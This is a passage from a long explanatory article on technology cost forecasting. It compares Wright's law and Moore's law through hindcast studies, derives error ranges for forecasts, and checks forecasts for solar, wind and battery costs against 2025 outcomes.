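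In the older series, the cost of geothermal electricity fell by 5% a year for 26 years, with a learning rate of 47%. In IRENA's data, however, the cost of electricity from new geothermal plants rose by 53% between 2010 and 2025, so a forecaster who extrapolated the older trend would have got the direction wrong. The two series cover different plants, though, and developers build so few geothermal plants that a handful in expensive places can move the average.

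IRENA's projections adjust its learning curves for costs that vary by region and may not fall with experience, such as wages, permits and grid connections. On this basis, Dardour and colleagues expect the installed cost of solar farms to fall to $351 a kilowatt by 2035, a decline of about 6% a year, half the past rate. They expect onshore wind to fall to $792, a decline of 2% a year. They call these trajectories indicative rather than predictive.

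### Parts and whole systems

Factories make solar modules and battery cells by the million, but solar farms and storage plants also need land, cables, permits and builders. The learning rate for a module or cell can therefore be a poor guide to how fast the cost of a whole plant falls.

In 2025, modules and inverters, which convert the modules' output to the kind of current the grid uses, made up an average of 35% of the installed cost of a solar farm across the countries in IRENA's breakdown. If the cost of these parts fell by 23% with each doubling and everything else stayed the same, the first doubling would cut the total by only 8%. Later doublings would cut it by less, for the reason Asher gave for aircraft, and the total could never fall by more than 35%.

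Solar module prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024 because Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories, but the installed cost of solar farms fell by only 26%. Dardour and colleagues report that the installed cost in Germany rose by 40% in 2025, to $850 a kilowatt, because the rest of the system became more expensive even as modules got cheaper.

Over the longer run, however, the rest of the solar farm must have got much cheaper too. The whole farm cost $5,399 a kilowatt in 2010 and $667 in 2025. If modules and inverters had made up only a third of the 2010 cost, savings on them alone could not explain that fall. Even if they had made up most of it, the cost of everything else would still have had to fall below $667. Their 35% share in 2025 can't be assumed for 2010, because the costs of different parts of the farm fell at different rates over those 15 years.

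Batteries have four commonly quoted prices, including those for cells, packs and complete storage systems. A cell is the basic unit that stores energy, and a pack joins many cells with a case and control electronics. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) gives pack prices from the research firm's yearly survey, and Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) gives the survey's figure for cells. IRENA's report covers complete storage systems that can discharge into the grid for several hours.

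| What the price covers | Price per kilowatt-hour, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | $74 | -5% | Energy-Storage.news |
| Pack, average for all uses | $108 | -8% | BloombergNEF |
| Storage system, without construction or grid connection | $117 | -31% | Dardour and colleagues |
| Storage plant, fully installed | $140 | Almost -30% | Dardour and colleagues |

Here the whole system got cheaper much faster than its parts. One reason is that the rows cover different mixes of batteries. The averages for cells and packs include electric cars, whereas storage plants overwhelmingly use lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper chemistry. Makers of storage systems were also competing hard for orders. Prices also depend on location. McKerracher, who heads BloombergNEF's clean transport research, gives an average pack price of $84 in China.

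Since 2010 the average pack price has fallen from $1,474 to $108 in 2025 dollars, or about 16% a year, although rising metal prices pushed the cost of storage cells up again in early 2026. IRENA's figures for installed storage fell even faster, from $2,634 to $140, or 18% a year. But the IRENA values for 2010 to 2015 come from a model based on experience curves, so fitting Wright's law to the full series would partly recover the model's own assumption.

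Costs can fall by 16% a year at an ordinary learning rate if production grows very quickly. According to Our World in Data, the total installed capacity of lithium-ion cells grew from 0.13 megawatt-hours in 1991 to 78,000 in 2016. That is about 19 doublings in 25 years, or one every 16 months. At that pace, a learning rate of 20% would make a product 16% cheaper each year. This isn't an estimate of the learning rate for battery packs, because the two periods overlap only in part.

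### What the collections leave out

Farmer and Lafond chose their series mainly by what was available. They set aside the 13 of 66 that showed no statistically significant downward trend in cost at the 10% level.

The test removes series with erratic costs as well as those with flat ones. American corn failed the test because its yearly cost changes varied about twice as much as those of primary aluminium, which passed, even though the cost of corn fell by about 2% a year over 34 years, much the same rate as for aluminium. Two of the 66 series are for magnesium. The test kept the 40-year series, in which costs fell by about 4% a year, and removed the 19-year series, which had no trend.

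Restoring all 13 lowers the median annual fall in cost only from about 7% to about 6%. What never entered the database probably matters more.

Raw materials are a large gap in the database. Farmer and Lafond mention work with other collaborators on more than a hundred minerals, whose prices all changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. Even a tenfold fall over that time would be only 2.3% a year. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. If the database had as many minerals as manufactured goods, its median rate of cost decline would be much lower.

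Chemicals are heavily over-represented. Of the 53 technologies that passed the test, 39 are labelled "chemical", a category that includes metals such as aluminium. Many of these series come from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, when it was promoting the experience curve to its clients and so had an incentive to print curves that sloped downwards. The book also came out just before the 1973 oil shock, so its records cover years when chemical plants were growing fast and their raw materials were cheap.

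Cost data are hardest to find for products that failed. If a new product stays expensive, few people buy it, so its makers get through few doublings of cumulative production and nobody has much reason to record its costs. All 66 technologies lasted long enough to leave at least eight years of data. Dutton and Thomas's survey has the same bias toward survivors, since a factory has to keep producing before anyone can measure its progress.

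### Choosing a rate for a new product

After cumulative production doubles five times, cost falls to 59% of its original level at a learning rate of 10%, 33% at 20% and 17% at 30%. All three rates are common in the surveys, so a forecast that uses only 20% for a product with no cost history greatly understates the uncertainty.

A forecast based only on a learning rate also leaves out the chance that cost won't fall at all. In the database, 13 of 66 technologies, or about one in five, had no significant decline. Suppose a new product has a one-in-five chance of staying at its original cost and otherwise has a learning rate of 20%. After five doublings of cumulative production, its expected cost is 46% of the original, about 40% higher than the 33% forecast from the learning rate alone. One in five is a rough estimate, because some of the 13 costs were falling erratically. For a new product,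 it is more likely to be too low than too high, since the database contains only products that survived.

A forecaster can do better than a general average by looking at similar products. The cost histories of DRAM and hard disks are likely to help in forecasting the cost of a new type of memory chip, but may mislead someone planning geothermal plants. If only part of a system is new, the assumed learning rate should apply only to that part. For example, if a new component makes up 35% of the cost and has a learning rate of 20%, the first doubling of its cumulative production cuts the total cost by 7%.

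## Which law has forecast better?

In tests on more than 50 technologies, Wright's law gave slightly more accurate forecasts than Moore's law. But for the Wright's law forecasts, the researchers used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. That advantage may account for the whole difference.

The tests use hindcasting, in which a researcher picks a past date, fits each formula to the data available by then, and compares its forecasts with the costs that followed. This is a harder test than fitting a line to the full record, because a formula can match past costs closely and still forecast badly.

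### Early tests on aircraft

In 1948 analysts at RAND needed cost estimates for alternative weapon systems. In *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production*, Alchian (1963) recalls the "potentially embarrassing error" of relating cost to the rate of output and ignoring the total number of aircraft built. Wartime production data made the mistake obvious. Alchian finished the study by 1949 but did not publish it openly until 1963 because it relied on classified data.

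According to Colasuonno's summary of the results, a curve averaged over the whole industry, or over one type such as bombers, gave a weighted average error of 25% for the first 1,000 aircraft. A curve fitted to the manufacturer's own past performance reduced the error only to about 22%.

Later tests produced errors of the same size. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2022) quotes a finding by Fox and colleagues that forecasts of the cost of later production lots, based on earlier ones, are off by about 25% in either direction. The errors are this large even when a single factory builds an almost identical product in large lots without a break. Johnstone's main explanation is that the curve is often not straight on logarithmic axes over a product's whole life.

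These results show how far Wright's law can miss, but not whether Moore's law would have missed by less.

### Alberth's twelve technologies

*Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) tested Wright's law on 12 technologies, including solar modules, DRAM, Brazilian ethanol and the Ford Model T. Alberth fitted the law to the first two data points, forecast the cost after one to six more doublings of cumulative production, then added the next data point and repeated the process. This gave up to 130 forecasts one doubling ahead, which usually meant two to six years.

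The errors averaged close to zero on a logarithmic scale, so forecasts that were too high roughly cancelled those that were too low. Individual forecasts could still be poor. For electricity from combined-cycle gas plants, forecasts two doublings ahead ranged from 18% below the actual cost to 10% above it, although the cost fell by only 22% over the 16-year record.

Forecast errors that cancel on a logarithmic scale don't cancel in dollars. If the actual cost is equally likely to be double the forecast or half of it, the average actual cost is 1.25 times the forecast. Alberth found this bias in the data. Average costs were higher than the curves had implied, and the gap grew with the number of doublings.

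Alberth also tried giving recent years more weight. This improved the forecasts for ethanol, whose cost fell faster per doubling as the industry grew, but worsened those for gas plants. Across all 12 technologies, it generally brought the average error closer to zero but spread the individual errors more widely.

Alberth's 2007 paper does not compare the experience curve with a time trend. Lafond and colleagues report that the journal version, published in 2008, did make this comparison and found the experience curve "vastly superior". No study of the larger samples described below has found so large a gap. Alberth's sample has only 12 technologies, so a few of them can determine the result. Solar modules, DRAM and ethanol supply 79 of the 209 data points in the 2007 version, and only four technologies had records long enough for forecasts six doublings ahead. Alberth also acknowledged that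 all 12 technologies had achieved some success.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using 62 technologies with unbroken records of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas, each relating the logarithm of cost to one or two variables.

| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall, by a small margin |
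| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Date | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worst at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual production, and cumulative production up to the previous year | Worst at long range |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and date | Dropped because of large, inconsistent errors |

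Goddard argued in 1982 that economies of scale explain all the fall in costs, and that cost therefore depends on how much an industry produces in a year, not on its experience. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined that idea with Wright's law, and Nordhaus combined Wright's law with Moore's.

For each technology, Nagy and colleagues fitted the formulas at a series of past dates and forecast the cost in every later year on record. After they dropped Nordhaus's formula, they had 37,745 forecast errors to compare.

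Wright's law forecast better than Moore's law, whose errors grew faster as the forecasts reached further ahead, but the difference was barely significant at the usual 5% level. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast under any of the formulas.

Nagy and colleagues took the poor short-range forecasts from Goddard's formula as a sign that firms learn from experience as well as benefiting from scale. This is weak evidence, because Moore's law, which uses no production data, also beat the formula at short range. Annual production is erratic, so forecasts that depend on it are probably erratic too. A smooth variable such as the date would then forecast better even if firms had learned nothing from experience.

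### What "2.5% per year" means

Nagy and colleagues report that forecast errors grow at a typical rate of 2.5% per year. This does not mean that a forecast is 2.5% out after one year, or 25% out after ten.

The 2.5% figure is the yearly rise, about 0.025, in a transformed forecast error. This "root error" is the square root of the absolute value of the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between actual and forecast costs. It grows roughly in a straight line as the forecast reaches further ahead, which makes it convenient for statistical work. It starts at between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the formula, and rises by between 0.024 and 0.028 a year.

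Squaring a root error and raising 10 to the result converts it back into an ordinary error. The table shows the ordinary errors for a root error that starts at 0.17 and rises by 0.025 a year.

| Years ahead | Root error | Root error squared | Typical ratio between actual and forecast cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.038 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.087 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.420 | 0.176 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.670 | 0.449 | 2.81 |

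After ten years, the actual cost is typically about 50% above the forecast or a third below it. After twenty, it is typically nearly three times the forecast or little more than a third of it. The ten-year error ranges only from a factor of about 1.45 for the best formula to 1.66 for the worst, so switching to the best formula would leave most of the error.

### The advantage of knowing future production

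Lafond and colleagues compared only Wright's law and Moore's law, using 51 technologies from nearly the same database. They fitted each law to five yearly changes at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They divided each forecast error by the volatility of that technology's cost so that the most erratic technologies would not dominate the averages.

Wright's law again forecast slightly better than Moore's law. Its advantage was clearest at the longest range, but Lafond and colleagues gave this little weight because they had few forecasts that far ahead. The two laws' errors were very similar. When Moore's law gave too high a cost, Wright's law usually did too, by a similar amount.

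Both contests gave Wright's law the actual production figures, and the estimates for solar modules show how much this can matter. The yearly shocks to log cost have a standard deviation of 0.145 around Wright's law and 0.153 around Moore's law, so Wright's law fits a little better. But growth in cumulative production also varies from year to year, with a standard deviation of 0.133. With a Wright exponent of 0.38, that adds uncertainty of 0.38 × 0.133, or 0.051, to log cost. If the two kinds of shock are independent, their variances add up:

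√(0.145² + 0.051²) = 0.154

A forecaster who knew only the average growth rate of production would do no better with Wright's law than with Moore's, but one who also knew about large orders or factories under construction might still do somewhat better with Wright's law.

Actual production can also contain information about the cost the forecaster is trying to predict. If a product's price drops unexpectedly, people buy more of it and production rises. Putting that higher production into Wright's law lowers the cost forecast, even if the extra production did nothing to reduce the cost.

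### Technologies with uneven growth

Because of Sahal's identity, products with uneven growth are the most useful for telling the two laws apart. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, nine products have growth in cumulative production with a standard deviation above 0.12. Wright's law fits the yearly cost changes better for five of them: transistors, DRAM, solar modules, titanium sponge (the raw form of the metal) and primary magnesium. Moore's law fits better for hard disks, laser diodes, polystyrene and Danish wind turbines, though some of the gaps in both groups are tiny. Wright's law has its clearest lead for titanium sponge, with unexplained yearly variation of 0.075 against 0.099 for Moore's law. Moore's law has a lead of similar size for hard disks, with 0.314 against 0.364 for Wright's law. These figures measure fit to past changes, not forecasting accuracy, but they don't show Wright's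 law doing consistently better when production grows unevenly.

The 2016 study by Magee and colleagues favours Moore's law, because performance improved exponentially even where patenting did not. But Lafond and colleagues describe its measure of experience as annual patent output, which is closer to the annual production in Goddard's law than to the cumulative production in Wright's. The study also tested how well the formulas described past progress, not how well they forecast it.

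Lafond and colleagues cite another difficulty for Wright's law. Funk and Magee noted in 2015 that some technologies had improved significantly while their makers gained hardly any production experience. Wright's law would have forecast almost no progress for them.

### Why extra variables can make forecasts worse

Costs depend on many things besides the date and cumulative production, including research spending, the price of materials and the size of factories. Adding more of them to a formula never worsens its fit to past costs, but it often makes the forecasts worse.

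The following invented data show how this happens. Cumulative production grows at an almost constant rate, while the logarithm of cost falls by an average of 0.12 a year.

| Year | Growth in log cumulative production | Change in log cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | -0.10 |
| 2 | 0.32 | -0.16 |
| 3 | 0.31 | -0.10 |
| 4 | 0.33 | -0.17 |
| 5 | 0.29 | -0.07 |

Suppose growth slows to 0.25 a year for the next ten years. The table compares forecasts from three formulas fitted to this record.

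| Formula | Fitted values | Forecast change in cost per year | Cost left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | m = 0.12 | -11% | 30% |
| Wright | b = 0.39 | -9% | 38% |
| Nordhaus | b = 2.6, plus a rise of 0.686 a year in log cost | +4% | 143% |

Nordhaus's formula accounts for 91% of the variation in the yearly cost changes, far more than either of the others, but its forecast is absurd. Costs happened to fall faster in the years when production grew slightly faster. Because growth varied only between 0.29 and 0.33, fitting the formula to those small differences produces an enormous Wright exponent, along with a steep upward trend over time that brings the average back to the right level. These two large effects nearly cancel as long as growth stays close to 0.31, but not when it slows to 0.25.

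Statisticians call this overfitting, meaning that the formula matches random shocks that will not recur. It is especially likely when records are short or when variables move together, as time and cumulative production usually do. Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's formula for this reason. They also blame the extra variable in Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula for its poor long-range forecasts.

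Alberth also points out that forecasters have to predict any extra variables they add. A formula that includes research spending may explain past costs well, but forecasting with it requires a forecast of research spending, and firms publish little even about their past spending.

Analysts continue to test more complicated formulas. *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?* (Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard curve with one that adds the rate of production, using United States Air Force programmes. Tsai and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation for technology in general, including some that used hybrid methods with machine learning. They concluded that more evidence was needed to establish whether the hybrids forecast better than traditional methods.

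### Formulas and expert judgement

The usual alternative to both laws is to ask experts. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts made in various earlier years. Some forecasts came from surveys of experts, and the rest from models that used either Wright's law or Moore's law.

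The models did better than the experts overall. Their middle forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. The experts' ranges for 2030 costs were again generally narrower than the models', although the earlier results suggest the experts had reason to be less certain.

Both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because widespread policies, along with social and market forces, changed the whole energy sector. The models extrapolate from past data, so their forecasts couldn't account for such a change.

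Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that experts surveyed in 2015 did not foresee how fast wind power costs would fall. The learning rate for the cost of onshore wind electricity then averaged 35 to 46% over five years, two to four times its long-term level. Wright's law with the long-term rate would also have underestimated the fall. If the true rate is 40% and a forecaster uses 13%, the cost forecast is 45% too high after one doubling of cumulative production.

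*Clean technology cost projections*, which describes a data set for people who model energy systems, notes that many cost projections are still too high, especially for solar power and batteries.

When a new technology has no cost record to extrapolate, experts are often the only source of information, as CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out. They may be more useful if forecasters don't ask them about costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method, published by Sievert and colleagues in 2024, that asked experts to rate how complex each component was and how much it had to be adapted to customers' needs, then projected costs from the learning rates of older technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected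 ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. This is encouraging, but it covers only three technologies, and a wide enough range would overlap with almost any outcome.

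## How wide should the range around a cost forecast be?

For a product whose price is as erratic as the solar module's, the 95% range around a ten-year forecast runs from roughly a third of the forecast to three times the forecast, even when the forecast is based on 33 yearly price changes. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for such ranges and tested it on past costs.

### Future shocks and a misjudged trend

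The formula assumes that log cost follows a random walk with drift, so it accumulates yearly shocks, which have standard deviation K. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift m from n yearly changes and forecasts h years ahead.

Each future shock has variance K². If the shocks are independent, their variances add up, so h years of them contribute hK².

The estimate of m will also be a little wrong. It is an average of n yearly changes, so its variance is K²/n. The forecaster subtracts it once for every year ahead, which multiplies the error by h and its variance by h². This contributes h²K²/n. Past shocks caused the error in the trend and future shocks cause the rest, so the two parts are independent and the total is

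variance of the error in log cost = K²(h + h²/n)

The square root of this is the standard deviation, s. A 95% range runs from the median forecast divided by e^(1.96s) to the median multiplied by the same factor. The table gives that factor for a product with K = 0.15, the value for solar modules.

| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes | 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
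| 5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

Forecast errors come from future shocks to cost and from misjudging the trend. A longer record of past costs reduces only the second kind of error. It hardly helps with next year's forecast, where nearly all the error comes from a shock that hasn't happened yet, but it helps a great deal with a 20-year forecast. The two sources of error are equal when the forecast is for as many years ahead as the record covers, and the misjudged trend dominates in longer forecasts.

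The table treats K as known, but with only five yearly changes K is also a rough estimate. The forecaster should then replace 1.96 with 2.78, from Student's t distribution, which makes the ranges in the first column even wider.

As in Alberth's tests, the average outcome in dollars is higher than the median forecast, here by a factor of e^(s²/2). This factor grows for forecasts further into the future. Someone budgeting for many purchases needs the average rather than the median.

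### Shocks that persist

Real shocks are not independent. After setting aside eight doubtful estimates, Farmer and Lafond had 45 technologies, and in 35 of them an unusually good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind. Part of this pattern may come from averaging costs over each year, which makes neighbouring yearly changes look alike. Whatever the cause, successive shocks in the same direction add up instead of cancelling, so the range around a forecast should be wider than it would be if shocks were independent.

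Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each year's shock hit the cost again in the following year. Lafond and colleagues give a simple approximation for long records and distant forecasts:

variance ≈ K² × (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) × (h + h²/n)

Farmer and Lafond's preferred θ of 0.63 makes the standard deviation 38% larger, while the 0.19 that Lafond and colleagues used for Wright's law makes it only 17% larger. Lafond and colleagues averaged the estimates for each technology, whereas 0.63 is the value that best reproduces the errors of actual forecasts. Either short records make the direct estimates too low, or something else, such as shifting trends, adds to the forecast errors and raises the θ that fits them. The larger value is safer for a practical forecast.

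### The formula for Wright's law

With Wright's law, the forecaster estimates the exponent b instead of m. Lafond and colleagues derived the matching formula:

variance = K²(h + F²/P)

K is now the standard deviation of the shocks that remain after accounting for the part of each year's cost change that follows Wright's law. F is the total growth in log cumulative production over the forecast period, and P is the sum of the squares of past yearly growth in log cumulative production. If cumulative production always grows at the same rate, F²/P equals h²/n and the formula is the same as before.

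If production grows more slowly than in the past, an error in b matters less, because the forecaster multiplies it by less growth. In a 12-year forecast for solar modules based on 40 yearly changes, the contribution from this error, F²/P, falls from 3.1 at the past growth rate to 0.8 if growth halves. Future shocks contribute 12 in both cases, so the range narrows by only about 8%. A forecaster who also has to predict production needs a wider range.

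### Over 6,000 forecasts

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by hindcasting with 53 technologies. They estimated m and K from five yearly changes at a time and forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own K and by the growth in error that the formula predicts over that many years. If the formula is right, the rescaled errors should follow one distribution, whether the forecast is for the cost of beer one year ahead or transistors 20 years ahead.

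With independent shocks, the average squared error was about twice what the formula predicted. With θ = 0.63, the errors matched the predicted distribution well and grew with the forecast horizon as predicted, up to 20 years. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit these same errors, so the overall fit is not independent evidence for the formula. But adjusting one number could not have produced a match at 20 different horizons if the errors had grown in some other way. Lafond and colleagues also found the errors of Wright's law compatible with their version of the formula.

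Technologies with long records count more heavily in the test because they produce more forecasts. American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about a fifth. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively.

A more serious problem is that the 53 technologies exclude the 13 whose costs showed no significant decline, and nobody forecasting partway through could have known which those would be. Technologies whose progress stalled were more likely to be excluded, so the test probably understates how often costs end up far above the forecast. Even in this favourable sample, progress tended to be slower than forecast at the longest horizons, although the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

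Farmer and Lafond also looked for extreme shocks occurring more often than a normal distribution predicts, and found little evidence of them. There has since been an extreme shock in memory chips. The price of the laptop DRAM chip more than doubled in the year to October 2026, whereas on its old trend it would have fallen 36%. With DRAM's K of 0.38, that is a shock of at least three standard deviations, which a normal distribution would produce about once in 700 years. Scarcity caused the jump, but buyers still had to pay the higher price.

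### Faster progress is less steady

Technologies that improve quickly also have larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, the size of the shocks, K, is roughly 0.02 + 0.76m, where m is the rate of improvement. This line accounts for 87% of the variation in K, though a few very fast technologies strongly influence the fit. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that investing in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

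Using the full records and independent shocks, the 95% range ten years ahead is about 14% either side of the median for milk and a factor of 14 either side for DRAM. Despite DRAM's much wider range, the formula gives both products less than a 1% chance of costing more in ten years than today, because DRAM's median forecast falls by 99% and milk's by only 18%.

### Solar modules from 2013 to 2025

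Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast started from $0.82 a watt in 2013, with m = 0.10. They had 33 yearly changes and a K of 0.15. For 2025, 12 years ahead, the median forecast is

0.82 × e^(-0.10 × 12) = $0.25

The variance is 0.15² × (12 + 144/33), or 0.368, and the standard deviation is 0.607. Dividing and multiplying the central forecast by e^(1.96 × 0.607), or 3.3, gives a 95% range of $0.08 to $0.81 in 2013 dollars. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from future shocks and the rest from uncertainty about the trend.

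With θ = 0.63, the range widens to between $0.05 and $1.23. The formula then gives a 7% chance that modules would cost more in 2025 than in 2013. For 2030, Farmer and Lafond put that chance at about 5%. With independent shocks it would be just over 1%, so the treatment of correlation matters most for unlikely outcomes.

The actual price was below the median forecast. Dardour and colleagues report that large solar farms cost $667 a kilowatt in 2025. Modules and inverters made up about 35% of that, or 23 cents a watt. US prices overall had risen by a little over a third since 2013, so this is about 17 cents in 2013 dollars. The 35% is an average across countries and may not suit the global figure, but even a share of one half would give only 25 cents in 2013 dollars, with inverters still included.

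Modules would have had to sell for less than about 10 cents a watt in 2025 money to fall below the narrower range, and less than about 7 cents to fall below the wider one. Manufacturers were selling into a glut, so some sales may have come close.

A correct forecast with a range this wide is weak evidence for the method. The top of the narrower range is nearly 11 times the bottom, and a much worse model could have produced a forecast inside it. The thousands of hindcasts are a better test than any single outcome.

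A wide forecast range can still help an investor choose between technologies, even when it is uncertain which will be cheaper or when. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. The chance that solar is cheaper than this rival reaches 50% in 2024. If the rival's cost never changed at all, the chance would be about 72% by 2030.

### Home solar in 2020

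Nagy and colleagues made an earlier forecast from data ending in 2009. They expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. These ranges show the expected size of the error, so a good many outcomes should fall outside them. Nagy and colleagues stressed that the ranges were not confidence limits.

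Electricity from large solar farms cost a global average of 5.7 cents in 2020, close to the forecast, but the forecast was for residential systems. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of industrial-scale solar at about two-thirds of the residential cost, which would make the residential cost about 8.6 cents, or 40% above their forecast. If home systems cost twice as much as large ones, the figure would be 11.4 cents, only just inside the range. Adjusting for inflation since 2009 makes the gap somewhat smaller. The forecast was reasonable, but probably too low.

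Most forecasters of the period missed in the other direction, and by more. Nine teams that model the energy system for climate policy produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year, which brought it to about a fifth of its 2010 level by 2020, compared with about three-quarters under the average projection.

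### Adding up a whole energy system

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) uses Wright's law with error ranges to estimate what the world's energy will cost up to 2070 under three scenarios. In the Fast Transition, solar, wind, batteries and hydrogen replace fossil fuels by around 2050. In the Slow Transition, this takes until around 2070, and in No Transition, fossil fuels continue to dominate. All three scenarios supply the same energy services, with demand growing by 2% a year.

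For oil, coal and gas, they used a model in which prices fluctuate but drift back towards a long-run average, because after inflation these fuels cost about what they did 140 years ago. For the newer technologies, they used the Wright's law model of Lafond and colleagues, with its θ of 0.19. The two models give differently shaped ranges. In the Fast Transition scenario, the 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 is about $2 to $40 a megawatt-hour, a factor of 20, while oil's is $20 to $110 a barrel, a factor of 5.5.

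They then simulated the future 100,000 times. Each time, they drew 666 random numbers: a Wright exponent for every newer technology and a shock for every technology and year. They then added up the cost of each scenario.

The Fast Transition was cheaper than No Transition in about 80% of the comparisons. The expected saving depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future money. It was about $12 trillion at 1.4% and $5 trillion at 5%, without counting any benefit from avoiding climate change. A scenario built around nuclear power cost about $25 trillion more than No Transition at the 1.4% rate, even though Way and colleagues assumed that the cost of nuclear electricity would stay level. The historical data implied that it rises by about 15% with each doubling of cumulative output.

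### Objections to the 80%

One objection is that the result follows from the cost models. Way and colleagues reply that every model's results depend on its assumptions, and that complicated models only make the dependence harder to see. They add that their models had at least passed tests on past data, and that different data would have led to a different answer. The reply is fair, but the tests covered forecasts only up to 20 years ahead, and the scenarios run for 50 years.

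Many energy models set floor costs, levels below which a technology's cost is never allowed to fall. Way and colleagues use none, and they list 22 floors that other studies had set for solar systems. Two were above the actual average cost when they were published, including one of $2,626 a kilowatt in 2014, when the average was $2,393. By 2025 the average had dropped below 17 of the 22. Those floors were too high, though this doesn't prove that there is no floor.

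Critics can also question whether building more solar panels makes them cheaper. Way and colleagues concede that experience does not directly cause costs to fall, but they reran everything with Moore's law and reached similar conclusions. The Fast Transition saves even more under Moore's law, because costs keep falling after growth in production has slowed. The case for using cheap solar power therefore holds even without a causal link between production and cost, though the claim that rapid building makes it cheap requires one.

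The 80% is also conditional on the scenario. Way and colleagues do not forecast how much anyone will build. They consider the Fast Transition plausible because it has solar, wind and batteries growing slightly more slowly for about a decade than they have in the past, but they expect it to require strong policies. The total includes extra spending on electricity grids, about $140 billion a year by 2050, calculated at a fixed unit cost with no error range.

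The simulation draws each technology's shocks separately. In reality, a rise in interest rates or metal prices can hit solar, wind and batteries together. Separate shocks partly cancel when added up, so leaving out shared ones probably makes the range for the total too narrow. A wider range would bring the 80% probability closer to even odds. The model also leaves out the possibility that people would switch to something cheaper if solar or hydrogen turned out very expensive. Way and colleagues point out that this omission works in the opposite direction.

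### The forecasts against costs in 2025

Way and colleagues started their forecasts from 2020 costs, so five years of results are now available. The table shows forecasts for 2025 based on their exponents and error estimates, assuming that annual generation grew by 30% a year for solar and 10% for wind. The actual costs are from IRENA, converted to 2020 dollars.

| Electricity cost per megawatt-hour | 2020 | Median forecast for 2025 | 95% range | Actual, 2025 |
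|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | $57 | $38 | $21 to $66 | $36 |
| Onshore wind | $41 | $36 | $26 to $50 | $27 |

The solar forecast was almost exactly right, which was partly luck, since the range was wide. The actual cost of wind was near the bottom of its range, and under the formula a cost that low had only about a one in twenty chance. Part of the gap between the forecast and actual cost of wind reflects China's large share of construction rather than faster learning.

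Grid batteries also got cheaper quickly. Way and colleagues used a starting cost of $310 a kilowatt-hour, and a fully installed storage plant cost $140 in 2025, or about $115 in 2020 dollars. With their exponent of 0.421, the median forecast would have fallen that far only if cumulative battery production had grown more than tenfold in five years, or about 60% a year.

All three errors favour the Fast Transition, since the newer technologies cost about the same as the median forecast or less. But most of the savings come decades later, and the higher prices of storage cells and sales of solar wafers below cost in 2026 are less encouraging.

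## Does making more of something cause its cost to fall?

A forecaster can use Wright's law without knowing why it works, as long as the pattern continues. But a government that subsidizes production to make a product cheaper will succeed only if producing more causes costs to fall. If costs fall over time regardless of production, the subsidy buys more of an expensive product without lowering its price.

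Even if production does lower costs, the subsidy needed to make a product competitive depends on how strongly it lowers them. Suppose an industry has made a million units, the latest unit cost $100 to make, and the product could compete without a subsidy at $60. With a Wright exponent of 0.4, cumulative production has to reach 3.6 million units before the cost falls to $60, and covering the gap until then takes about $37 million. With an exponent of 0.25, production has to reach 7.7 million units, and the subsidy comes to about $81 million.

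Policy analysts like learning curves because the curves can justify early investment in technologies that are too expensive today, as Nordhaus (2011) notes in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*. He warns that overestimating the learning exponent biases models that choose the cheapest mix of technologies. These models count savings on all later units as a benefit of each extra unit, so they tend to select the technology whose exponent is most overestimated.

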